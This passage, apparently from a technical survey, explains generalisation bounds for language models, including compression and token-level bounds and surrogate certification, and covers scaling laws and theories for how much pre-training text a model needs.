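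| Random guessing, GPT-2 vocabulary | – | 15.62 | 10.83 | 99.99% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 2-bit | Tokens | 4.28 | 2.97 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, 2-bit | Tokens | 4.52 | 3.13 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 2-bit | Tokens | 6.14 | 4.26 | 56.2% |
| Random guessing, Llama 2 vocabulary | – | 14.97 | 10.38 | 99.99% |

The GPT-2 and Llama 2 figures are not directly comparable, because the models divide text into different tokens and the bounds use different data. The 6.14 bits for the largest model come from the paper's full results. A shorter table in the same paper gives 6.39, which is probably an error, since it almost exactly matches the full results for the chat version of that model. The penalty for size is so large partly because Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss. An inequality that also used the variance could reduce it.

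For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from stored counts of what followed the previous few. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 7.3 nats. A chain that used four had a bound of 15.5 nats because it had to store so many counts, while a quantised GPT-2 restricted to four previous tokens had a bound of 5.5 nats. Simple word-pair statistics therefore can't account for the GPT-2 result. But the GPT-2 bound of 5.3 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 195 tokens, while the loss of the normally trained model of the same size was equivalent to guessing among 20.

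### What the token-level bound covers

The numbers are lower partly because the token-level bound covers a different quantity. It limits the expected loss, averaged over positions in the data, when the next token at each position is redrawn from the true distribution of text given the same preceding context. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not cover different contexts.

Suppose the data contains a news report that begins "The minister resigned on". The guarantee covers how well the model would predict other words that might have come next in that report, such as a different day of the week. It does not cover a new report about another minister, which the document-level bound does cover if the report comes from the same source.

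For the Llama 2 models, the relevant contexts are those in Amber, because Meta has not disclosed their training data. The bound is still valid because the inequality holds for every possible file at once, however the model was made.

The paper argues that this is a real test because many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model that had memorised only the actual continuation would do badly on redrawn ones. It confirms that next-token distributions are often broad, using Llama 2 as a stand-in for the true distribution. It also estimates the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and finds correlations of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, a measure of prediction loss. But these correlations come from only four models, which differ mainly in size, and almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly across them.

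To illustrate the gap with a contrived example, suppose a developer adds a rule that makes the model write nonsense after a particular ten-word phrase absent from the training data. The rule adds a few hundred bits to the compressed model and leaves the training loss unchanged, so the token-level bound barely changes. A phrase that never appears in millions of independently drawn documents must be rare in new ones, but proving this requires a bound that uses documents as the unit, which brings back the larger penalty. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that future bounds could combine the independence between documents with the martingale argument within each document.

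In some uses, only the known contexts matter. Biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing sequence and use a model to decide which amino acid to put at a given position. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on antibody sequences, with a vocabulary of only 29 tokens, and obtained a bound of 1.1 nats, compared with 3.4 for random guessing. The guarantee still covers only sequences in the data, not newly discovered antibodies.

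### Certifying a model through a simpler one

These bounds apply to the compressed model, but a developer may want to deploy the original. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) transfers the guarantee from the compressed model to the original. It calls the model to be certified the target, and uses "surrogate" for a simpler model that behaves similarly and already has a good bound.

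Whenever the target gets an input wrong, either the surrogate gets it wrong too or the two models give different answers. It follows that

target's error rate ≤ surrogate's error rate + rate of disagreement

An Occam or PAC-Bayes bound can limit the surrogate's error rate. Measuring how often the surrogate and the target disagree requires fresh inputs but no correct answers, because the tester only compares their outputs. The calculation used for a held-out test then converts the measured rate into an upper limit on the true rate. Neither step depends on the target's size or requires its developer to change the model or its training.

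Bazinet and colleagues tested this on four classifiers. Two were image networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and one for small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). The other two were the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

With a compressed surrogate, the error bound for the digit classifier was 3.5%, and its measured error was 0.5%. For the photograph classifier, the bound was 35% and the measured error was 5.8%. The photograph surrogate had a measured error of 15%, so it often disagreed with its target, and the bound counts every disagreement as a possible error by the target. Earlier methods that apply to unmodified networks gave much looser bounds. One based on the size of the weights gave an error bound of several hundred million per cent for the digits,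 and another gave 87%, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

The tightest bounds, 1.8% for digits and 17% for photographs, came from the simplest surrogate, a second network that Bazinet and colleagues trained on a random subset of the training data and tested on the rest. This is a held-out test of the surrogate, so these bounds don't depend on compression.

For the reviews, they kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained a SubLoRA addition of about two kilobytes to imitate the target. The pre-trained weights add nothing to the description length if they were fixed without using the reviews. The surrogate's description length entered the bound twice because the surrogate had also learned from the inputs used to measure disagreement. They used a loss with a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a measured loss of 0.010 and a bound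 of 0.152, which is not far below the maximum.

The method can also compare two models without certifying either. Bazinet and colleagues showed that the error rates of some versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 quantised to four bits were within about two percentage points of the originals'. A developer with a guarantee for a quantised classifier could use such a result to extend the guarantee to the full-precision one.

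Surrogates mainly reduce the need for labels. If labels are available, a direct test is usually better. For example, a digit classifier that makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 fresh labelled images has an error rate provably below about 0.7% at the same confidence level. Surrogates therefore offer less for pre-training, where the labels come from the text itself, because anyone with enough fresh documents to measure disagreement could measure the target's loss on them instead. Surrogates would be more useful for judging whole answers, which take a lot of effort to check, but Bazinet and colleagues leave text generation to future work. They also warn that a good surrogate for a very complex model may be hard to find.

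## How the bound changes with model size and whether it explains anything

The token-level bounds for the Llama 2 models get worse with size, from 3.0 nats at 7 billion parameters to 4.3 at 70 billion, although larger models usually predict text better. This is partly because Lotfi and colleagues computed them all on the same data set, so a larger model's longer description was spread over the same number of tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and the bound then behaves differently.

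### Growing the model and its data together

Compute-optimal training means choosing the model size and the amount of text that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with N parameters, trained once through D tokens, with the formula

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other constants come from the fit. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best N and D grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

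Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a generalisation bound for compute-optimal models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. The bound depends on the complexity C, which is roughly the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. With b bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, C is about b × ln 2 / 20 at every model size. For 3 bits per parameter, that is about 0.10, which the paper rounds to 1/9.

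The earlier token-level penalty, Δ√(C/2), would therefore no longer grow with the model, but with a loss range of 13 nats it would stay at about 3 nats.

### A penalty that uses the variance

Freedman's 1975 inequality improves on Azuma's by using the variance of the loss as well as its range. Its bound is tighter when most losses stay near their expected values, but computing it requires the variance under the true distribution of text, which is unknown.

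Finzi and colleagues replaced the unknown variance with a quantity they could compute from the training data. Before looking at each token, they calculated the average loss the model would have if that token were drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. They then used the differences between the model's actual loss on each token and this average in place of the variance.

A betting argument shows why this works. Let A = (Y − X)/Δ, with Δ large enough to keep A above −1, and fix a number s between 0 and 1. Imagine a gambler whose wealth is multiplied by 1 + sA at each token. Given all the earlier text, the average of this factor is 1 + s × E[A], which is at most e^(s × E[A]). If we divide each factor by that limit, the running product has an average of at most 1, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 −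 δ,

average of (E[X] − X) ≤ (Δ/s) × ( ln(1/δ)/D + average of (sA − ln(1 + sA)) )

The last term is about s²A²/2 when A is small, so it is close to zero if the losses stay close to Y. Dividing δ among the possible model files, as in the Occam bound, extends the result to the trained model. The final form is

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + ΔC + Σ√C

where Σ measures how much the losses vary around Y. The leading term is now proportional to C, so halving C halves it. Under Azuma's inequality, halving C would have reduced the penalty by only 29%.

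To limit the range of the loss, the model's predictions again need smoothing. The paper chooses the best amount of smoothing by calculation, which splits ΔC into two terms, and then adds the cost of quantising the model. In its example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each parameter takes 3 bits, and there is one parameter per 20 tokens:

| Source of the penalty | Formula | Example, nats | As compute-optimal models grow |
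|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | C ln V | 1.22 | Constant |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 | Constant |
| Quantisation | Quantised model's training loss minus the original's | 0.10 | Falls |
| Variation in the loss | Σ√C | 0.03 | Falls towards a minimum |

The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of 2 nats, the bound would be 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 45 tokens, and a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing among about seven. Like the earlier token-level bounds, this one does not cover new documents.

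### The test on Pythia

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data and snapshots from throughout training are public, so the researchers could pick the snapshot at which each model had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They quantised these snapshots to 4 bits per parameter with GPTQ, which rounds the weights column by column, and computed bounds at 99% confidence.

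Both the bound and the measured loss fell as the models grew. The variation Σ followed the curve 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54). This fit leaves out the largest model, which failed to quantise properly, possibly because its snapshot was the only one from the very end of training. The values for the two smallest models are interpolated because the snapshots were too sparse at that stage of training.

The fitted curve also never drops below 0.27, so the Σ of 0.1 in the paper's worked example looks too low. But raising it even to 0.4 would add only another 0.1 nats to the total.

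A bigger problem is that little of the penalty depends on size. At 4 bits, C is about 0.14, so description length and smoothing together add about 2.0 nats for every model. On the fitted curve, the variation term falls from 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion. A hundredfold increase in size therefore reduces a penalty of more than 2 nats by only about 0.16, plus any reduction in the quantisation term. Most of the improvement in the bound comes from the training loss, which falls for reasons the bound doesn't explain. A falling upper bound on the gap also does not prove that the gap itself falls, although the paper's title implies that it does.

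### How much information a model absorbs

The penalty would shrink faster if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Other researchers have found that larger models quantise better, although the effect is weak with GPTQ. Finzi and colleagues offer a more general argument based on prequential coding, a way of transmitting a data set by training a model on it.

Suppose a sender transmits the training text to a receiver, and both start with identical untrained models and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first token using the model's predictions, which takes as many nats as the model's loss on that token. Both then train on the token in the same way, so their models still match, and the sender encodes the next token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The length of the message is the sum of the losses recorded just before each update, which is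 the area under the loss curve.

If the receiver had started with the trained model, the text alone would have cost about D times the final loss. The difference between the two lengths is an estimate of the information in the model:

information in the model ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss before the update − loss of the final model)

For example, suppose a model with a billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens, with an average loss of 3.6 nats over the whole run and 3.0 nats for the final model. The estimate is 0.6 × 20 billion = 12 billion nats, or about 17 billion bits. Storing the parameters at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits, so at this size prequential coding gives a worse bound.

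The advantage reverses for large enough models. If the loss falls with more data as D^(−β), the area between the loss curve and its final level grows as D^(1−β), more slowly than D. On the Pythia models, the estimate grew as about 600,000 × N^0.5. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times more text, would therefore hold only 10 times as much information, and C would fall to a tenth.

Prequential coding becomes more compact than 4-bit storage at about 20 billion parameters according to the paper's text, and at about 30 billion according to a figure caption. Setting 600,000 × √N equal to 4N gives about 22 billion. All three estimates exceed the size of the largest Pythia model, and the fitted exponent is uncertain by ±0.1, so the actual crossover could be far from any of them.

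The argument also falls short of a proof. An upper bound on the information in the model requires a lower bound on the length of the shortest encoding of the text given the model. The final loss gives the length of one such encoding, but a shorter one may exist. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not a strict bound. They also acknowledge that the argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given, so it can't explain why the model absorbs so little.

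### Whether a bound explains low error

Many theorists want a bound to explain why a model's error is low, which a held-out test cannot do. Several negative results have cast doubt on whether bounds can explain this for neural networks.

The series began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016), in which networks that had memorised random labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs got 90% of new photographs wrong, no better than guessing. A bound that depends only on which functions a network could learn is the same for real and random labels. It therefore has to allow a 90-point gap between training and test error in both cases, and cannot explain why the gap is small for real labels.

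An Occam bound passes this test because it depends on how much information the trained model contains. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories must contain about 50,000 × ln 10, or 115,000 nats, of information. The bound then adds √(115,000/100,000), or 107%, to the error rate, so it is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. For real labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

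Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, also found that bounds based on the size of the weights can grow with more training data, even as test error falls. In networks trained on handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times more data would reduce the error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds' dependence on m improved when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

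They blamed uniform convergence, the technique of proving a limit that holds for every candidate model at once. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and very many that are pure noise. One step of training gives a linear classifier that weights the useful coordinates correctly but also adds up the noise from the training examples. That added noise hardly affects predictions on new inputs, because their noise is unrelated to the training noise, so the classifier's true error is close to zero.

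Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a data set exactly as probable as the original, but the classifier trained on the original gets every example in it wrong. A bound that holds for all the learned classifiers on all typical data sets must cover this case, so it must be close to 100%. This is true even if all the candidate classifiers have a tiny true error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same way.

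Deleting the noise weights would leave a short description and a good bound, but only for the edited classifier. In this example, no extension of that bound can explain why the original classifier works. A similar objection applies to the Pythia bounds, which limit the loss of a quantised and smoothed model. The objection matters to someone who wants to know why the original model generalises, but not to a developer who deploys the quantised one.

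*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved a broader result, that no bound computed only from the training data and the model can be tight for all learners and all distributions when data is scarce. Suppose a learner sees the labels of 500 out of 1,000 pictures, and any labelling of the pictures is possible. If its guesses on the other 500 are no better than chance, it gets about 250 wrong, or 25% of all the pictures. If it happened to favour the true labelling from the start, it gets none wrong. An observer who sees only the 500 labels and the final model can't tell which has happened, so any single estimate of the error is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the two cases. A further theorem shows that if a bound also uses the training algorithm, and the algorithm learns some kinds of data well, the bound must be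 loose for some other kinds.

The two negative results are less damaging than they sound, because a useful bound doesn't have to be tight for every conceivable kind of text. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for, and they accept that other researchers may not consider universal tightness important. Both results also concern models that are large relative to their data, whereas compute-optimal language models have 20 training tokens per parameter, and Wilson notes that language models are often not overparameterised. However, Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the negative results are much more relevant to a guarantee about new documents than to one about new tokens.

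### Soft preferences for simple models

Wilson argues that the puzzle arises from looking at what a model could fit instead of what it tends to fit. His example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that increases steeply for higher powers. Given points on a straight line, it learns a straight line, because using the higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Given random points, it uses the higher powers to fit every point. Wilson calls this preference for simpler solutions, which does not rule out complex ones, a soft inductive bias.

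He believes that neural networks have a similar preference and that it grows stronger with size. One suggested reason is that, in larger networks, simple parameter settings make up a larger share of all the settings that fit the data. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low and got networks that generalised about as well as normally trained ones. He says it is still an open question why larger models compress better.

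Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that this relies on an assumption about the world. In classical theory, a short list of candidates guarantees a small gap for any distribution. A preference for simple models, however, helps only if simple models happen to fit the data. What counts as simple also depends on the code, since any model, however strange, has a short name under some code. They apply the same point to compression bounds, which are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code.

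The Occam bound partly explains why a trained model generalises. Once the code is fixed, the bound holds for every distribution, and anyone can check whether the model's file is small. If it is, the bound explains why the model's training loss is close to its loss on new data. It does not explain why training on English text produces models with small files, and Finzi and colleagues concede much the same about their own results.

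### When every token is new

There is a simpler explanation for most large language models of the past few years, because their developers trained them on each token only once or a few times. When a model sees a token for the first time, its loss just before the update measures its performance on fresh data. The average of these losses estimates the population risk, regardless of the model's size.

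Suppose a developer records the loss on each of the last 100,000 documents of a run before the model trains on it. If smoothing caps the loss at 13 nats, the margin at 99% confidence is 13 × √(4.6/200,000), or 0.06 nats. This margin covers new documents from the same source, while the 1.8-nat penalty in the example above covers only new continuations of old ones. The guarantee applies to the average loss of the slightly different models that existed during that stretch. It also requires the documents to be independent, with no copies earlier in the run.

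The gap between this fresh loss and the final model's loss on its training text should also be small, because each token has influenced the parameters through only one update. Finzi and colleagues themselves describe the gap as extremely small when data are repeated little or not at all. A bound of about 2 nats therefore does little to explain a gap that the training procedure almost guarantees will be close to zero.

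*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) shows where the question goes instead. It splits a network's test error into two parts:

test error = error of the same network trained on fresh samples at every step + the difference that reusing samples makes

In one comparison, a network trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images had nearly the same test error as one trained for a single pass over 5 million, although the first had a large generalisation gap. For a model trained in a single pass, the second part is zero by definition, so its test error depends only on how quickly training reduces the loss on fresh data. That speed is a matter of optimisation, and a bound on the generalisation gap doesn't determine it.

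Compression bounds can still be useful when a model is trained in one pass. An outside auditor who has no record of the losses during training and no fresh text from the same source can compute a compression bound from just the finished model and its training data.

### When the data run out

Once a model starts its second pass through the data, the loss before each update no longer measures performance on new text. Repeated passes are becoming more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows only 3%.

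*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that, for the models they studied, repeating data for up to four passes was nearly as good as using new data, with rapidly diminishing gains after that. Kim and colleagues tested more passes, using only 200 million tokens of web text. For a model with 300 million parameters, the loss on held-out text first fell with more passes and then rose. Adding parameters eventually hurt too, even with the number of passes tuned for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The scaling law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for repeated data cannot predict a rise in loss with more passes, because it assumes that the loss always falls.

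The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls all the parameters towards zero during training. The largest models worked best with about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the held-out loss fell steadily with size, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is in billions of parameters. The curve comes from only four model sizes, but the result fits Wilson's account well, because the larger models stopped overfitting when training gave them a stronger preference among the functions they could learn. The result also limits how widely we can apply a conclusion that Zhang and colleagues drew from image networks, which generalised well without any such regularisation.

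The bounds help little here, because C increases when the data stay fixed and the model grows. At 4 bits per parameter, the bound of Finzi and colleagues would be vacuous even at zero training loss unless there were about three distinct tokens per parameter. The 300-million-parameter model had two-thirds of a token per parameter, and its description-length term alone would be about 45 nats.

A bound based on file size can even get worse as predictions improve. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their outputs. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower held-out loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of eight predicts better than one model but takes eight times the storage, so its bound would be worse. However, a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate the eight kept 83% of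 the improvement. Most of what the ensemble had learned therefore fitted into a much smaller file, which gives some support to the view that simplicity matters, although that file would still be far too large for a useful bound.

Later work suggests that overfitting also depends on details of training that the bounds do not account for. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that diffusion language models overfit much less than ordinary ones when data are repeated, and looks for ways to get the same benefit in an ordinary model by altering the inputs and labels during training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size (the amount of text used for each update) materially affects the best loss achievable with a fixed data set.

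These experiments used small models. The largest in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 3 billion distinct tokens, and the paper warns that its conclusions may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A developer who plans many passes over a larger collection has no useful bound, and needs to set aside some text before training to see when the loss on that text begins to rise.

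## Estimating how much text pre-training needs

A developer has to decide how much text to collect before there is a model to test or compress. The usual guide is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Solving for D gives an empirical sample-complexity curve, the number of tokens a model of that size needs to reach a chosen loss.

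### Solving a scaling law for the amount of text

More text lowers only the last term. For a model so large that A/N^α is negligible, getting within ε of the floor E takes

D = (B/ε)^(1/β)

tokens, so halving ε multiplies D by 2^(1/β). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated β at 0.37, which means about 6.5 times as much text for each halving. For comparison, halving the bank's error took twice as many notes if one of its rules was perfect and four times as many otherwise. On the same fit, cutting the data term from 0.1 nats to 0.05 takes the requirement from about 0.6 trillion tokens to about 4 trillion, and lowers the total loss by only 0.05 nats.

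A small model stops improving earlier because more text does not reduce A/N^α. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, worked this out exactly for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it, through a layer of limited width. Part of the model's extra error shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but the part caused by the narrow layer remains however much text the model sees.

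The curve is sensitive to how one fits it. Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimate of β was 0.285, which makes each halving cost 11 times as much text. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the original estimates fitted them poorly. One of the lead authors of the original work then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Solving both curves for D, with unlimited model size, gives these requirements:

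| Target loss, nats | Tokens needed, original fit | Tokens needed, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95 billion | 120 billion |
| 1.9 | 380 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 1.8 | 3.9 trillion | Out of reach |

Both columns describe the same family of experiments, and they nearly agree at 2.0 nats. They differ more at lower losses because the floor E is 1.69 nats in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit. The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, so whether a loss of 1.8 nats is possible remains uncertain even with the better fit.

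How a model's parameters are counted matters less, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three ways of counting them give nearly the same constants. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the data exponent separately for each model size and got values from about 0.3 to 0.6, so halving the data term could take 3 to 10 times as much text. The exponent also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 0.298 for computer code, which means about 10 times as much text per halving. It also fitted a rival formula to the same 117 runs. The rival was slightly more accurate and had no floor, whereas the usual formula had a floor of 0.22.

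A developer planning a large run has to extrapolate, and the usual formula is less accurate when used this way. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error when extrapolating to more data was over twice that of a newer law in which the effects of model size and data interact. The formula also has no counterpart to δ, so a developer can't use it to work out how likely its estimate is to be wrong.

### Deriving the exponent from the text

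A theory of why the loss follows a power law would give more reason to trust the extrapolation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent from two properties of the text. Their symbol β is unrelated to the β in the fitted law. The argument has four steps:

1. Words that are far apart tell us less about each other. For every pair of tokens, count how often the second appears n places after the first, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The results form a square table. Its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the table, shrinks roughly as n^(−β).
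2. A finite amount of text hides weak patterns. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of about D^(−1/2), as in an opinion poll. A pattern at distance n is visible only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, which takes about n^(2β) tokens.
3. Solving for n gives the longest context a model can learn to use from D tokens, which grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty, or conditional entropy, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

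Putting the usable context from the third step into the fourth gives

loss above the floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On TinyStories, β is 0.88, so doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text (2^1.76). γ is 0.325, so that doubling removes about 20% of the remaining loss.

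| | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Exponent measured in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

The measured ranges come from the first five points of each learning curve for GPT-2-style transformers. Including all 12 points for TinyStories lowers its range to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a departure once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

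They also tested the theory in more detail. If it is right, the learning curves for different context lengths should have the same shape once rescaled using β and γ, and the curves mostly did. For a model in the style of Meta's LLaMA, however, the curves matched best with β at about 0.65. The formula would then give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. They do not explain this difference.

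The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context it can detect, but a model might detect distant words long before it can use them well. If the loss from poor use of context falls as D^(−k), the overall exponent is the smaller of k and γ/(2β). On TinyStories, k was larger than 0.185 at every context length up to 12 tokens, as the theory requires. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that store counts of short word sequences.

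The exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are not interchangeable with the 0.37 of the fitted law. If they were, an exponent of 0.185 would mean 42 times as much text for each halving instead of 6.5. The two smaller exponents come from straight lines fitted to the loss itself on logarithmic axes, while the fitted law first subtracts a floor of 1.8 nats. Without that subtraction, the fitted law is much flatter, with a slope of only about 0.08 where its data term is 0.5 nats, for example. The texts differ too.

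A developer can't yet use this theory to plan a large training run. It gives the exponent but not the constant in front, so a developer can't calculate how many tokens a model needs to reach a given loss. Measuring γ also requires training some models first, because long contexts are too varied to count directly. The tests covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent may change when there is enough text to use these longer-range correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues describe the extension to trillions of tokens as an open question. They also note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found power-law learning curves on artificial data with no explicit power laws, which suggests that their mechanism is not the only one.

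### Changing what the model predicts

In this theory, the text determines how fast the loss falls, but only for a model that learns by predicting tokens. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) calculate what could change with a different training target. They motivate the work by noting that leading language models train on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many as a child encounters before reaching adult-level competence.

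The calculation uses an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates a string from the top down, much as a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. It starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with a group of s symbols, chosen at random from that symbol's m permitted groups. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and after L rounds the string has s^L visible tokens. Every level has v different symbols, and no two symbols share a permitted group.

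Learning the language means discovering which groups come from the same hidden symbol. Such groups are interchangeable, so they appear in the same surroundings, and a learner can find them by comparing what occurs nearby. This works well for groups near the bottom. For a hidden symbol higher up, the path to any visible token passes through more random choices. Each unresolved choice has m possible outcomes and multiplies the number of strings needed by about m. The requirements are:

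- About m^L labelled strings if the model learns to predict the symbol at the top.
- About v × m^(L+1) strings if it learns to predict missing tokens.
- About v × m³ strings if it predicts its own latents, meaning the internal representations it has already formed of the hidden symbols.

The third figure doesn't depend on depth, apart from a logarithmic factor. Once the model has inferred one level, it can use that level's symbols as if they were the visible text. Inferring the next level is then the same problem as inferring the first, with the same short path.

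Suppose there are 16 symbols per level, eight permitted groups for each symbol and two symbols in each group. With four levels, strings are 16 tokens long, and by the formulas token prediction needs about 524,000 strings and latent prediction about 8,200. With ten levels, strings are 1,024 tokens long, and token prediction would need about 137 billion strings, while latent prediction would still need about 8,200. The formulas leave out constants, so only how these figures grow with the number of levels is meaningful.

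Korchinski and colleagues proved the third result for an algorithm that repeatedly clusters groups by their surroundings. The algorithm recovers every hidden level below the top with probability at least 1 − δ if all permitted groups are about equally common, different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings, and the clustering method tolerates small errors. They then trained data2vec, an existing method in which a network predicts its own representations of masked tokens. With four levels, the number of strings it needed grew as about m^2.8, close to the predicted m³. For a transformer of matching size that predicted masked tokens, the number grew much faster, as m^5.

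It is unknown whether real text would show a similar saving. The artificial language has a fixed tree shape, no ambiguity and no recursion, such as one clause containing another. Korchinski and colleagues propose training data2vec and a next-token predictor of the same design on increasing amounts of data. They expect a large difference between the two when data are scarce and little difference when data are plentiful.

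### A bound for transformers

Korchinski and colleagues' theorem covers a clustering algorithm, whereas language models are transformers. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* proves a rate for deep transformers under a different model of text. In this model, each document has a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, drawn independently of the other documents. The score of each possible next token is the sum of one part from rules shared by all documents and another from the hidden context. Both parts depend only on a fixed number of preceding tokens and change smoothly when a token is replaced with one of similar meaning.

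Under these assumptions, the expected KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's is at most the sum of four terms, up to constants and logarithms:

W/n + n^(−2s/(2s + a)) + T^(−2u/(2u + b)) + W^(−2u/(k − 1))

Here n is the number of training documents, T is their length and W is the vocabulary size. The shared rules have smoothness s, and the context part has smoothness u, which is at most 1. The input dimensions of the two parts are a and b, and k is the number of coordinates that describe a token's meaning in context.

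| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| W/n | Learning a representation of every token | More documents |
| n^(−2s/(2s + a)) | Learning the shared rules | More documents |
| T^(−2u/(2u + b)) | Working out the context of a new document | Longer documents |
| W^(−2u/(k − 1)) | Gaps between the meanings of available tokens | A larger vocabulary |

Two collections with the same total number of tokens can therefore give different bounds. Adding documents does not reduce the third term, because the model has to infer each new document's context from that document.

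The second term can fall very slowly. If the shared rules depend on five preceding tokens with ten coordinates each, a is 50. With s equal to 1, the exponent is 2/52, so halving the term takes about 67 million (2^26) times as many documents. This is only an upper limit, and the paper suggests that simpler hidden structure in language could give a much faster rate.

The bound can't supply a token count either, because its constants are unspecified. It also applies only to predicting the last token in a document and assumes that training finds the best possible parameters. According to the paper, an extra term could cover imperfect training. The paper also acknowledges that its model of text is unrealistic in one important way. In real text, most tokens have a negligible chance of coming next, but the limits on the two parts of the score rule out such extreme differences in probability.

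### Facts that appear only once

Some errors remain even when a corpus is large enough to teach a model the patterns of language, because some facts follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on such errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pre-training.

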